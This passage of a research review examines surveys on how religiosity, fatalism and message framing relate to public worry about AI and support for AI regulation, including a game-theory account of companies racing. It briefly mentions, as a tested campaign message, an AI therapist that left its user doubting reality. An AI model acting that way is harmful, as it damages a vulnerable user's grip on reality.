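The study has no result for AI alone. Its technological category combined AI with disinformation, and a participant who rated it severe may have been thinking of fake videos during an election. Neither the universities nor the news reports give separate results for this category, so the findings in the tables are for all five kinds of risk together.

Only a large difference would make the technological category stand out, too. Random assignment put about 280 people in each category, so a correlation among the people who judged technology would have to differ by about 0.13 from the correlation among everyone else for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For example, if divine cause had a correlation of −0.20 with support for action in the other four categories and −0.10 for technology, the study would probably miss the difference.

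Religious believers might see AI differently from other global risks. People have attributed floods and plagues to God for thousands of years, whereas AI is plainly made by companies and isn't mentioned in scripture. Even someone who expects God to end the world might therefore treat AI as a problem that people caused and can fix. But believers who see current events as fulfilling prophecy can interpret AI the same way, as earlier believers did with the atomic bomb.

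A rough calculation shows how much beliefs about the end of the world could matter for AI policy if the general pattern did apply. In the AIMS survey, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 in support for slowing AI. The combination of beliefs that best predicts perceived risk has a correlation of 0.39 with it. Multiplying the two figures suggests that a rise of one standard deviation in the combined beliefs would go with about 0.19 standard deviations more support for slowing AI, which is close to the figure for distrust of AI technologies in the same survey. This assumes that both links are causal, and it leaves out any effect that does not pass through perceived risk, as the effect of belief in a divine cause seems not to.

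The actions in the survey are also very different from the AI laws that legislators are debating. They include martial law and spending ten percent of gross domestic product, which is roughly $3 trillion a year, or about three times what the United States spends on defence. An audit requirement would cost the public almost nothing by comparison and would not suspend anyone's rights. A large majority told Quinnipiac that AI companies should meet independent safety standards, but presumably few of them also wanted martial law.

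Support for extreme action may even be a poor predictor of whether someone supports regulation. A person who wants to overthrow the government is unlikely to trust it to inspect AI companies. A churchgoer who believes God will end the world when he chooses may oppose martial law because she respects the constitution, but still expect a company to test its product before selling it.

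## Religious commitment and attitudes to AI

Few researchers have asked the same people about both their religion and AI, and the results seem to conflict. Some surveys found that more religious people are more anxious about AI. Others found that they turn to chatbots more often for moral advice, and that AI researchers who are more religious are more supportive of governments encouraging one contentious kind of AI. Much of the conflict comes from failing to distinguish between feeling uneasy about AI, using it, expecting it to cause a catastrophe, and wanting laws to control it.

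### Who feels uneasy

*God or the Machine?* (January 2026) reports two surveys. The first measured religiosity and anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they saw in AI, and used more refined measures of religiosity. In both countries, more religious respondents tended to have more negative attitudes to AI.

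The study's abstract gives the direction of this link but not its size, and the link could be weak. Even a correlation of about 0.06 would be statistically significant with 1,021 people, as would one of about 0.10 with 411. The American survey also included only religious people, so it can compare the very devout with the less devout, but not believers with atheists.

For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They asked, "How religious would you say you are?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). People also rated how much they worried about eight possible outcomes of AI, including an AI robot recommending their cancer treatment, fake recordings that could influence an election, and kindergarten children preferring robot friends to human ones.

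The table shows how answers varied with religiosity, controlling for party, gender, race, education, income, use of AI writing tools and general attitudes to science and innovation. All four outcomes use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Change per extra point of religiosity | Difference between least and most religious |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about the eight outcomes | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Support for developing AI further | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.06 |
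| Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.06 |
| Expecting AI to have good effects on jobs, health care and so on | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.18 |

The most religious people were about half a point more worried than the least religious, a modest gap but larger than the one between women and men (0.27 points). Yet the most religious were no less willing to see AI developed, and no more likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits. They seem to have had more misgivings about particular uses of AI without opposing the technology as a whole.

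Age may explain part of the extra worry, since older Americans tend to be both more religious and more wary of AI, and the published results do not include age among the factors. On the other hand, religion may affect worry partly through trust in science, in which case holding that trust constant hides part of religion's effect.

Evidence from Poland is mixed. Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kozak and Fel in which strongly religious university students were more prone to fear AI than other students. But Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most intense and most varied feelings. Both findings could be true if only the most committed Christians are fearful, because Christians as a group include many who are Christian mainly by upbringing.

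Churchgoers also have their own worries that a general survey would miss. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attended services at least once a month. The survey asked them to agree or disagree with three statements.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity | 61% | 28% | 11% |
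| I see nothing wrong with my pastor using AI to help prepare sermons | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| I would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI | 42% | 43% | 15% |

People with evangelical beliefs were more likely than other churchgoers to be concerned about AI's effect on Christianity (67% compared with 55%) and less likely to be relaxed about AI-assisted sermons (40% compared with 49%). So among churchgoers, too, stronger religious commitment went with more unease.

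The survey included no questions about catastrophe or regulation, so it is not evidence of views on either. Someone worried about AI's influence on Christianity may be thinking of fake sermons, or of teenagers who confide in a chatbot instead of a youth leader. An audit of a company's most powerful model would not address either worry. The survey also had no non-religious comparison group, so it cannot show that churchgoers are more concerned about AI in general than non-religious people are.

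### Playing God

Why would faith make someone uneasy about a computer program? *God or the Machine?* tested three possible mediators in its American sample.

The first is moral progressivism, roughly the view that traditional moral rules should give way as society changes. Devout people tend to hold this view less strongly. If people with traditional morals see AI as another change from a culture they distrust, more religious people will be more likely to feel threatened by it, even though no scripture mentions machines.

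Another relevant belief, from the book of Genesis, is that God created humans in his own image. Believers who think this likeness consists in reason or language may feel that a machine with both lowers the status of human beings. But the belief can also reassure those who think only God can confer the likeness, because they have no reason to see a machine as a rival, however well it uses language.

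The third is aversion to "playing God", a discomfort with people taking on powers that seem to belong to God or nature. People have raised this objection to genetic engineering and cloning, and an atheist can share it. It differs from an objection to consequences because someone who thinks making artificial minds is presumptuous will still think so if the minds turn out to be harmless.

The researchers conclude that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may shape the link between religiosity and negative views of AI. The attitudes towards nature correspond to aversion to playing God, and social identity seems closest to moral progressivism. The researchers do not mention belief in God's image in this conclusion. The abstract gives no coefficients for these three factors, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the link each one explains.

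The order of cause and effect is also uncertain. A person who already dislikes AI, perhaps because it threatens her job, may choose the phrase "playing God" in a survey to express that dislike. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure aversion to "playing God" before people formed a view of AI, or test whether people who object to gene editing later become hostile to AI.

If aversion to playing God is an important mediator, it could affect which laws religious people would support. Rules on testing, audits and incident reports allow companies to build advanced AI and aim to make it safe. They don't address the objection of a voter who thinks humans should not make such things at all, and neither do campaigners who present AI safety regulation as a way to get the benefits with less risk. She might find a ban or a strict limit on development more convincing.

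### Asking a chatbot for moral advice

Despite these misgivings, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people seek moral advice from AI chatbots more often than less religious people do. The researchers surveyed 348 American adults in March 2025 and 347 in September, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The main question was "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They measured religiosity by how religious people considered themselves and by how often they prayed and attended services.

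| Measure | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with how religious people consider themselves | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with prayer and attendance | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Change in advice-seeking per extra point of prayer and attendance | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| The same, for people with similar politics, age, education, income and status | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Adjusting for politics and background barely changes the link, so they explain very little of it. The correlations may be higher for prayer and attendance partly because people reported how often they prayed, attended services and consulted chatbots on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", and some people choose high answers on any such scale. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the link also appears with the other measure of religiosity, which did not ask about frequency.

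Zheng and colleagues then looked for mediators. One was how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources that were neither AI nor religious. In the March survey, an extra point of prayer and attendance went with 0.256 points more of this general advice-seeking. Each point of general advice-seeking went with 0.882 points more use of chatbots for moral advice. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that passes through general advice-seeking:

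0.256 × 0.882 ≈ 0.23

That is about 70% of the total link of 0.32, compared with about 45% in September. In each survey, about another fifth of the link passed through seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities. The remainder was close to zero in March but 0.11 points in September, so something else may also matter.

Religious people therefore seem to ask chatbots for moral advice mainly because they seek it from many sources. Religious life gives people practice in taking moral problems to others, and a chatbot is one more option. This explanation is much less striking than a special affinity between faith and machines, and it is close to true by definition, since a person who often seeks moral advice from 13 sources will probably seek it from a fourteenth.

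The evidence that religious people see AI as a moral authority is weaker. In September, the link between religious practice and this view was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for politics and background. Among other possible explanations, belief that morality is objective explained almost nothing. Neither the tendency to see chatbots as humanlike nor deference to authority made a significant difference once the model included general advice-seeking and trust in chatbots.

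In the September survey, the link between religious practice and consulting chatbots was stronger among people who had easier access to other sources of advice, so a lack of other people to ask does not seem to explain why religious people use chatbots.

### Using AI and fearing it

Someone can ask a chatbot how to apologise to her sister and still fear what AI companies will build in ten years. She is judging the chatbot's advice in one conversation and can ignore it if it is bad, but her fear is about systems she will not choose to use and cannot switch off. People can use AI and still want stricter rules for it, just as people who drive every day can want stricter rules for cars.

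The two findings are statistically compatible. If religiosity had a correlation of 0.3 with seeking advice from AI and 0.1 with fear of AI, the correlation between advice-seeking and fear could lie anywhere from about −0.92 to +0.98. Religious people could therefore be above average on both even if people who consult chatbots were generally much less afraid than others. Palm and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern, in which worry was lower among people who used AI writing tools more and higher among more religious people.

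Zheng and colleagues suggest that some features of religious life could produce both wariness of AI and openness to its advice, through different psychological routes. Someone who takes moral guidance seriously may want more of it, and may also be quick to object when a machine is given authority it should not have. After Catholic.com launched an AI "priest", a public backlash led the website to remove the character's clerical title within two days. Visitors who objected to an AI presented as a priest might not have minded one that only answered questions about doctrine.

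However, nobody in these surveys answered questions about both moral advice and fear of AI, so we don't know how many religious people would take moral advice from AI and also fear it. The advice findings are not evidence that religious people are relaxed about AI's dangers or would oppose regulating it.

### AI that can feel

The most direct evidence on religiosity and AI law comes from a survey about AI with subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a viewpoint of one's own, from which one sees, hears, and feels pleasure or pain. The typical American put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 5%, and the chance that it would by 2100 at 60%.

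Each participant saw seven statements, chosen at random from 14, about what developers and governments should do and about the risks and benefits of such AI. They answered on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should pass regulation now, while 31% supported a ban and 41% opposed one. AI researchers were split 41% to 40% on regulating now, and 66% of them opposed a ban.

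The researchers then tested whether religiosity, measured from 1 to 7, predicted the answers when age, gender, left–right politics and use of AI stayed the same:

- Among the public, more religious people were more supportive of regulating now and of a ban.
- Among AI researchers, more religious people agreed more that governments should encourage the development and use of such AI.

Dreksler and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. With 14 statements and two samples, there were 28 tests of religiosity. If religiosity made no difference, about 1.4 of these would be expected to be significant by chance (28 × 0.05), and they mention three that were. The two results for the public are a little more convincing than this comparison suggests, because they concern related policies and point in the same direction.

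The effects are probably not large, but they could be large enough for the survey to detect. About 370 members of the public answered the statement on regulating now, and with that many answers, a correlation of roughly 0.10 or more is statistically significant.

The result for AI researchers is harder to interpret. It is a single result from about 250 people, so it may be due to chance. The researchers also came from several countries, and the analysis did not adjust for country. If those from more religious countries are also more enthusiastic about AI, religiosity would appear to increase support for AI even if it had no effect. Selection could also explain the result. Devout people who think that making minds is playing God are unlikely to become AI researchers, so the religious people who do enter the field may be those who see no conflict. Only 6.2% of invited researchers ended up in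 the sample, which makes the result less certain.

Religiosity and right-wing politics had opposite associations with the public's answers. People further to the right were less supportive of regulating now and more supportive of governments doing nothing. Religious Americans are more often right-wing, so a poll that compared believers with non-believers without adjusting for politics might find no difference. Adjusting for politics removed most of the religious gap in the climate data, but it may reveal a gap in attitudes to this kind of AI.

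These results can't be assumed to apply to AI in general. Creating something that can suffer comes closer to creating life than most engineering does, so aversion to playing God is probably stronger here than for a system that screens job applications. The survey also did not measure people's reasons for wanting regulation. A supporter of a ban might want to protect humans from the machines, protect the machines from suffering, or keep people from doing what she thinks only God should do.

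### Could AI be changing religion?

All these surveys measured religiosity and attitudes to AI at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that robots and AI make people less religious.

Their first study combined data on industrial robots in 68 countries with answers that about 2 million people gave between 2006 and 2019 to the question "Is religion an important part of your daily life?" Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference remained after adjusting for wealth, population, norms about having children, mobile phones and access to electricity.

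Three further studies looked for the same pattern on a smaller scale, in 110 metropolitan areas in the United States, among 69,021 New Zealanders over 11 years, and among the employees of an Indonesian organisation that was introducing AI. The results again linked exposure to robots or AI with declining religiosity. An experiment comparing people who learned about automation with people who learned about equally impressive scientific advances also supported the researchers' argument.

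Jackson and colleagues think that people turn to God partly for help with problems beyond human power, such as illness or a failed harvest, and that automation makes more of these problems look solvable without him. They argue that ordinary science has less of this effect because people do not credit it with nearly supernatural abilities.

Contact with AI could create a link between religiosity and unease about the technology even if faith had no effect on anyone's view of it. Suppose that people who work with AI gradually lose some of their faith and also get used to the technology, while people with little contact keep both their faith and their suspicions. A survey would then find religious people more uneasy.

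There are three reasons to doubt that this explains most of the link. First, Palm and colleagues still found religious people more worried among people with the same use of AI writing tools, although that is a crude measure of contact with AI. Second, at 3% per decade, religiosity would have fallen by only about one percent between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2025. Third, if using chatbots quickly eroded faith, the people who consult them most should be less religious, but those who consult them most for moral advice are more religious. However, the first two studies counted factory robots, and chatbots that millions of people talk to every day might affect belief faster or differently.

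Fear of AI could also make people more religious. Jackson and colleagues cite research showing that religiosity rises after natural disasters and wars, and someone alarmed by news about AI might start praying more. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by interviewing the same people several times to see whether their faith changes before or after their views of AI do.

### From unease to support for a law

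In an experiment within their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than proposals that put innovation first. This preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, found its effects on society unpredictable, and expected it to affect them personally. If religion increases these perceptions, it could also increase support for safety rules.

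A rough calculation suggests that the increase in support for slowing AI would be small. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, someone two points more religious than average would be 0.16 points more worried. If two points is about one standard deviation of religiosity, and worry scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, the difference in worry is 0.16 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.114 standard deviations. In the 2023 AIMS survey, each standard deviation of perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 standard deviations of extra support.

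That is about the smallest link a survey of 1,200 people can detect, which may be why religious people's extra worry did not show up as opposition to developing AI. The calculation assumes both links are causal and that worry about robot carers affects policy views in the same way as worry about extinction. It also leaves out moral objections, such as the belief that building AI is playing God, which could increase support for limits without making AI seem more dangerous.

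Support for AI regulation is common enough that it must include many religious people. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and that 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. If about 70% of adults belong to a religion, then even if every non-religious adult wants more regulation, just over half of religious adults (36% of all adults) must want it too. The true share is probably higher. These figures don't show whether religious people's support is related to their faith.

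The best evidence is on general unease about AI, which rose with religiosity in Chile and in two American surveys, though the one American survey that gives the size of the difference found it modest. There is almost no evidence on fear of catastrophe. Respondents in *God or the Machine?* who said AI is a threat may have meant a threat to jobs or human dignity, and the End of World Beliefs study has no separate results for AI. The closest question was in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, where 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. The researchers do not mention religiosity among the factors associated with agreement.

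The only direct evidence on support for regulation is the exploratory result on AI that can feel, where more religious members of the public wanted more regulation. None of these studies found that more religious members of the public wanted less regulation.

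## The belief that AI cannot be stopped

People don't have to be religious to think that human effort is useless against AI. An engineer who has watched companies race to release new models can be as fatalistic as someone who leaves the future to God, and can also be terrified. Fatalism about AI can mean at least three different beliefs, and each blocks support for regulation at a different point.

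| Belief | What it makes look pointless | What a worried person who holds it can still support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build advanced AI whatever the public or governments decide (technological fatalism) | Bans, pauses and limits on development | Testing, audits and liability for whatever companies build |
| Regulation cannot work | Any law that a government has to enforce | Boycotts, or safety work inside companies |
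| My own voice makes no difference | Writing to a politician, joining a campaign | Any law at all, if a pollster asks |

Technological fatalists can still support AI regulation. Nobody expects to abolish electricity, but building codes still govern how electricians wire a house. Most of the AI laws legislators are debating are closer to a building code than to a ban. Senator Blumenthal doubted that a pause on AI would ever happen, but he said so while chairing hearings on rules for AI.

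The belief that regulation cannot work damages public support more than the belief that AI cannot be stopped, because it applies to audits as much as to bans. Doubt about one's own influence probably reduces support in polls the least and participation in campaigns the most. In the 1980s, most Americans felt powerless to prevent nuclear war, yet a large majority favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons.

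### Climate fatalism

The largest study of secular fatalism and action is about climate change. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, analysed two surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Both were less common among people who thought climate change was unstoppable.

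Mayer and Smith also found that fatalism moderated the effect of perceived risk, meaning that the link between worry and action depended on whether people thought climate change could be stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who think it can be stopped, 30% of the unworried and 60% of the worried would pay a climate tax, while among fatalists the figures are 25% and 35%. Worry then adds 30 points of support among non-fatalists and 10 among fatalists, so a campaign that worried both groups equally would raise support three times as much among non-fatalists.

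These results come from surveys, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who doesn't want to pay may find it convenient to say that paying would be useless. Willingness to pay also differs from support for a law, because a law makes everyone contribute and so removes the worry that others will not.

Few Americans are climate fatalists in the strict sense. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,040 adults, conducted with Yale University. Only 16% agreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming, while 60% disagreed and 18% did not know. But 44% agreed that the actions of a single individual won't make any difference. At least 28% therefore thought individual action was useless without agreeing that it was too late, which is good evidence that these are separate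 beliefs.

The two later editions of the survey report results on worry but not on the "too late" question. In April 2026, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of adults were at least somewhat worried about global warming. If the share of fatalists has not changed much, at least half of all adults are worried and do not think it is too late.

The wording of the question matters here too. According to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, only 9% of Americans think it is already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. That claim should be easier to accept than "too late to do anything", but fewer people chose it. YouGov seems to have asked respondents which of several positions came closest to their own, so they could not simply agree with a single statement.

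People can also expect an effort to fail and still want their government to make it. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a March 2026 Pew poll of 3,524 adults. Despite the doubts in the headline, 87% of Democrats wanted more federal climate policy, compared with 31% of Republicans. Fatalism is unlikely to make nearly as large a difference as this 56-point gap between parties.

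### Does alarm make people give up?

When campaigners for AI safety warn about extinction, they might move people to act or convince them that nothing can help. Recent climate surveys show that fear and hopelessness can rise together. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and November 2025, the share of Americans who felt afraid when they thought about global warming rose six points to 45%, and the share who felt hopeless rose six points to 40%.

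Hopelessness did not visibly reduce action over those six months. The share who felt a personal responsibility to help went from 61% to 59%, and the share who had rewarded climate-friendly companies by buying from them went from 29% to 31%. Both changes are within the margin of error. The share who called the issue personally important fell from 64% to 59%, but returned to 65% the following April. Each survey sampled different people, though, and the averages could easily hide an effect on a minority who lost hope.

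Studies of other risks suggest how people respond to alarm without a remedy. Americans felt more hopeless in the weeks after the nuclear drama *The Day After* aired, but researchers found no change in viewers' opinions on arms control. In Kane and Perry's experiment, by contrast, people who read that humans control the Earth's future became more inclined to see climate change as a threat. Telling people that they have control therefore need not make them complacent, and may even make a danger easier to face because they can do something about it.

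### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about everyday harms instead. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

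The survey used maximum difference scaling, which makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them call every message important. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), enough for a reliable ranking.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which scored consistently whatever the wording. Messages about existential risk came last overall. They were the worst or second-worst in most groups, though they came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

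Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI.

The ranking shows which messages people find more compelling than others, but not whether any message would change their minds. The study had no control group and did not ask people about policy before and after they read the messages, so all 18 might raise support for regulation, or none might. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only which messages people chose.

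Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One unusual message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its other messages as best about as often as worst. A better message about extinction might similarly have raised that theme's average.

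Lack of concern doesn't explain why extinction did badly either. The paper cites polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the researchers' own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. The paper's claim that concern about existential risk was not clearly growing looks dated, because in September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

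If concern is similar but the messages do so much worse, another possible explanation is efficacy, the belief that action can work. A parent can imagine a law that keeps chatbots from befriending her child and a petition that helps pass it, but she may have no idea what would stop a superintelligent machine. The test did not measure efficacy, so this explanation is a guess. The focus groups also complicate it, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore do better than others in a test like this one and still leave people thinking that the government has nothing to do with the problem.

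The paper also treats *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, and says it succeeded because people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But the studies of its viewers found more attention to nuclear war and no change of opinion. This is a weaker result than the paper suggests, though attention is still useful because politicians tend to ignore issues that voters rank low, and voters in the five countries ranked AI low.

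Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed because of everyday harms will also protect people from catastrophes. An outcry over chatbots and teenage suicide could produce independent audits, safety testing and liability rules, which a regulator could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that it could also produce only age limits and content warnings. The outcome probably depends on what campaigners ask for once they have the public's attention.

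### Do people think anyone can control AI?

Pollsters have asked about control over AI in several ways, but seldom whether anyone can stop it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, for example, asked whether people expected developers to build superhuman AI, which measures expectation rather than fatalism.

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how much control they had over whether AI is used in their own lives. Only 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. But 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier, and only 17% were comfortable with what they had. A resigned public would not be so keen for more control. The question was about AI in people's daily lives, such as a bank's chatbot, and someone could feel powerless over that while thinking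 Congress could easily regulate the companies.

Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar feeling in their five-country research, where people described technological change as something that happens to them. They link this to a wider grievance among people who think the system does not work for them. If they are right, some apparent fatalism about AI is distrust of whoever is in charge, and people who feel that distrust may be angry enough to want strict laws.

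Other surveys have measured related beliefs, but not whether people think AI can be stopped. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries how predictable AI's effects on society are, but a person can find the effects unpredictable and still think AI's arrival is certain. They also asked whether AI requires regulation, but someone can answer yes without thinking that regulation would succeed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a more useful question about the extent to which testing an AI system can prevent its use for harmful purposes. This measures belief in one particular safeguard.

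There is much more evidence on whether people think the government can regulate AI well. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 36% of voters were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down slightly from 39% in 2023. Gottfried and colleagues found a much larger change within each party in Pew's surveys.

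| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |

The parties most likely changed places because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. For many people, then, "the government cannot regulate AI" seems to mean that the current government will not do it well. An election can reverse this judgement about politicians, but a true fatalist would be just as doubtful whoever was in office.

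People can also doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively and still want more regulation. In October 2026, 74% of Democrats told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation of AI. If Democrats' confidence had not changed since Pew's survey in February, at least 48% of them both wanted more regulation and doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively.

Such people may want stronger rules because they think the existing ones are inadequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of opinion in the European Union, found that people's views on whether current rules were appropriate were among the most influential predictors of support for legal requirements. Ideology seemed to affect support mainly through these views. A pollster who hears that regulation "isn't working" should therefore ask whether the person wants to strengthen it or give up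 on it.

No published study yet seems to link technological fatalism about AI to support for policy. The nearest result comes from Bullock and colleagues, who found a small and uncertain link between support for slowing AI and trust in government. They measured that trust mostly by asking whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

### Is the belief correct?

Fatalism may be true even if it is unhelpful to campaigners. The best case for it rests on competition. Several speakers made this case in the Senate hearings that Rachel Leach analyses in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Dally also spoke of preserving America's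 lead, and Senator Chris Coons said that China was insisting on AI that reinforces the Communist Party's values.

A simple model shows why competition makes restraint hard. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back for safety. The table gives the first company's payoffs in invented units, and the second company's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
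|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a company scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each company therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both score 1 when they could have scored 3 by holding back together. The people in charge may race even if they sincerely fear the outcome. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

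But while this argument counts against relying on voluntary restraint, it doesn't count against law. Suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 units on any company that races. Racing now yields 2 if the rival holds back and −1 if the rival races, while holding back still yields 3 and 0 in those cases. Each company does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. The fine only has to exceed the advantage of racing, which is 1 here, and the government has to be able to detect who is racing.

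Countries are harder to restrain because no world government can fine them. A voter may reasonably fear that strict American rules would let China take the lead in AI, and this is the strongest reason for fatalism.

The best reply is that bitter rivals have restrained a dangerous technology before. As Trippenbach and colleagues note, the movement against nuclear proliferation in the 1950s and 1960s led to international treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, even though most Americans had doubted a few years earlier that the Soviet Union would let inspectors in. But these limits came only after the bomb had been built, and both countries kept enough weapons to destroy each other. This history is therefore evidence that governments can limit a technology, but not that they can prevent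 it from being built.

Software is much easier to copy than a missile, as Dally's argument implies. But training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, and Leach cites research showing that nearly all AI developers depend on the infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A regulator therefore has only a few companies to watch during training. A model is far harder to control after someone has published it.

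Ordinary law has already changed what AI companies do. In 2024, Meta used people's data to train its Llama models and let them opt out only in the European Union, where privacy law protected them. This is a modest example and concerns privacy rather than catastrophe, but it shows that regulation can affect how companies develop AI.

Leach also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. If rules can slow AI down, it is not unstoppable. A defender could answer that rules slow only the country that adopts them, and that the technology arrives anyway from elsewhere. This more limited claim depends on how far behind other countries are and whether they would agree to rules of their own.

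Some claims that AI is inevitable leave out real options, such as not building it. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society has time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once.

A belief about politics can help make itself true. A pause on AI cannot pass if most senators who want one won't propose it because they think it would fail. In Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, the sustainability campaigner Solitaire Townsend makes the same point about climate change: "Fatalism can become a self-fulfilling prophecy."

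### How to test it

An experiment could test whether claims of inevitability reduce support for AI rules. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of three short articles. One would argue that rival companies and countries will build superhuman AI whatever anyone decides. Another would argue that its development depends on choices that governments can influence. Both would describe the danger in the same words, so that only the claim about control differed. The third would cover an unrelated topic.

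Participants would then rate how dangerous AI is and answer separate questions on whether anyone can stop it, whether regulation works and whether their own voice matters. They would then say whether they support audits, a slowdown and a ban. Suitable questions already exist. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments that varied how independent and how sentient an AI seemed, then measured perceived harm and support for bans. Finally, researchers could invite participants to email their representative, because agreeing with a law in a survey takes much less effort than asking for it.

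If about half of people support a policy, the study would need roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between them. Three groups would need about 4,700 people in total. Mayer and Smith's results suggest that a warning has less effect on people who think AI is unstoppable. Testing this would mean also varying the danger described to participants, and detecting a five-point difference in the warning's effect would take about 12,500 people in four groups.

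If the article on inevitability reduced support for a ban but not for audits, campaigners could ask for audits without arguing about whether AI can be stopped. If it reduced support for both, they would first have to show people that rules can work. If it reduced only the number of people who sent the email, polls could still show large majorities for regulation while politicians heard from very few people.

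## The view that AI replacing humans is evolution

If a law somehow stopped advanced AI, a technological fatalist might be relieved, but a successionist, who thinks it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, might be disappointed.

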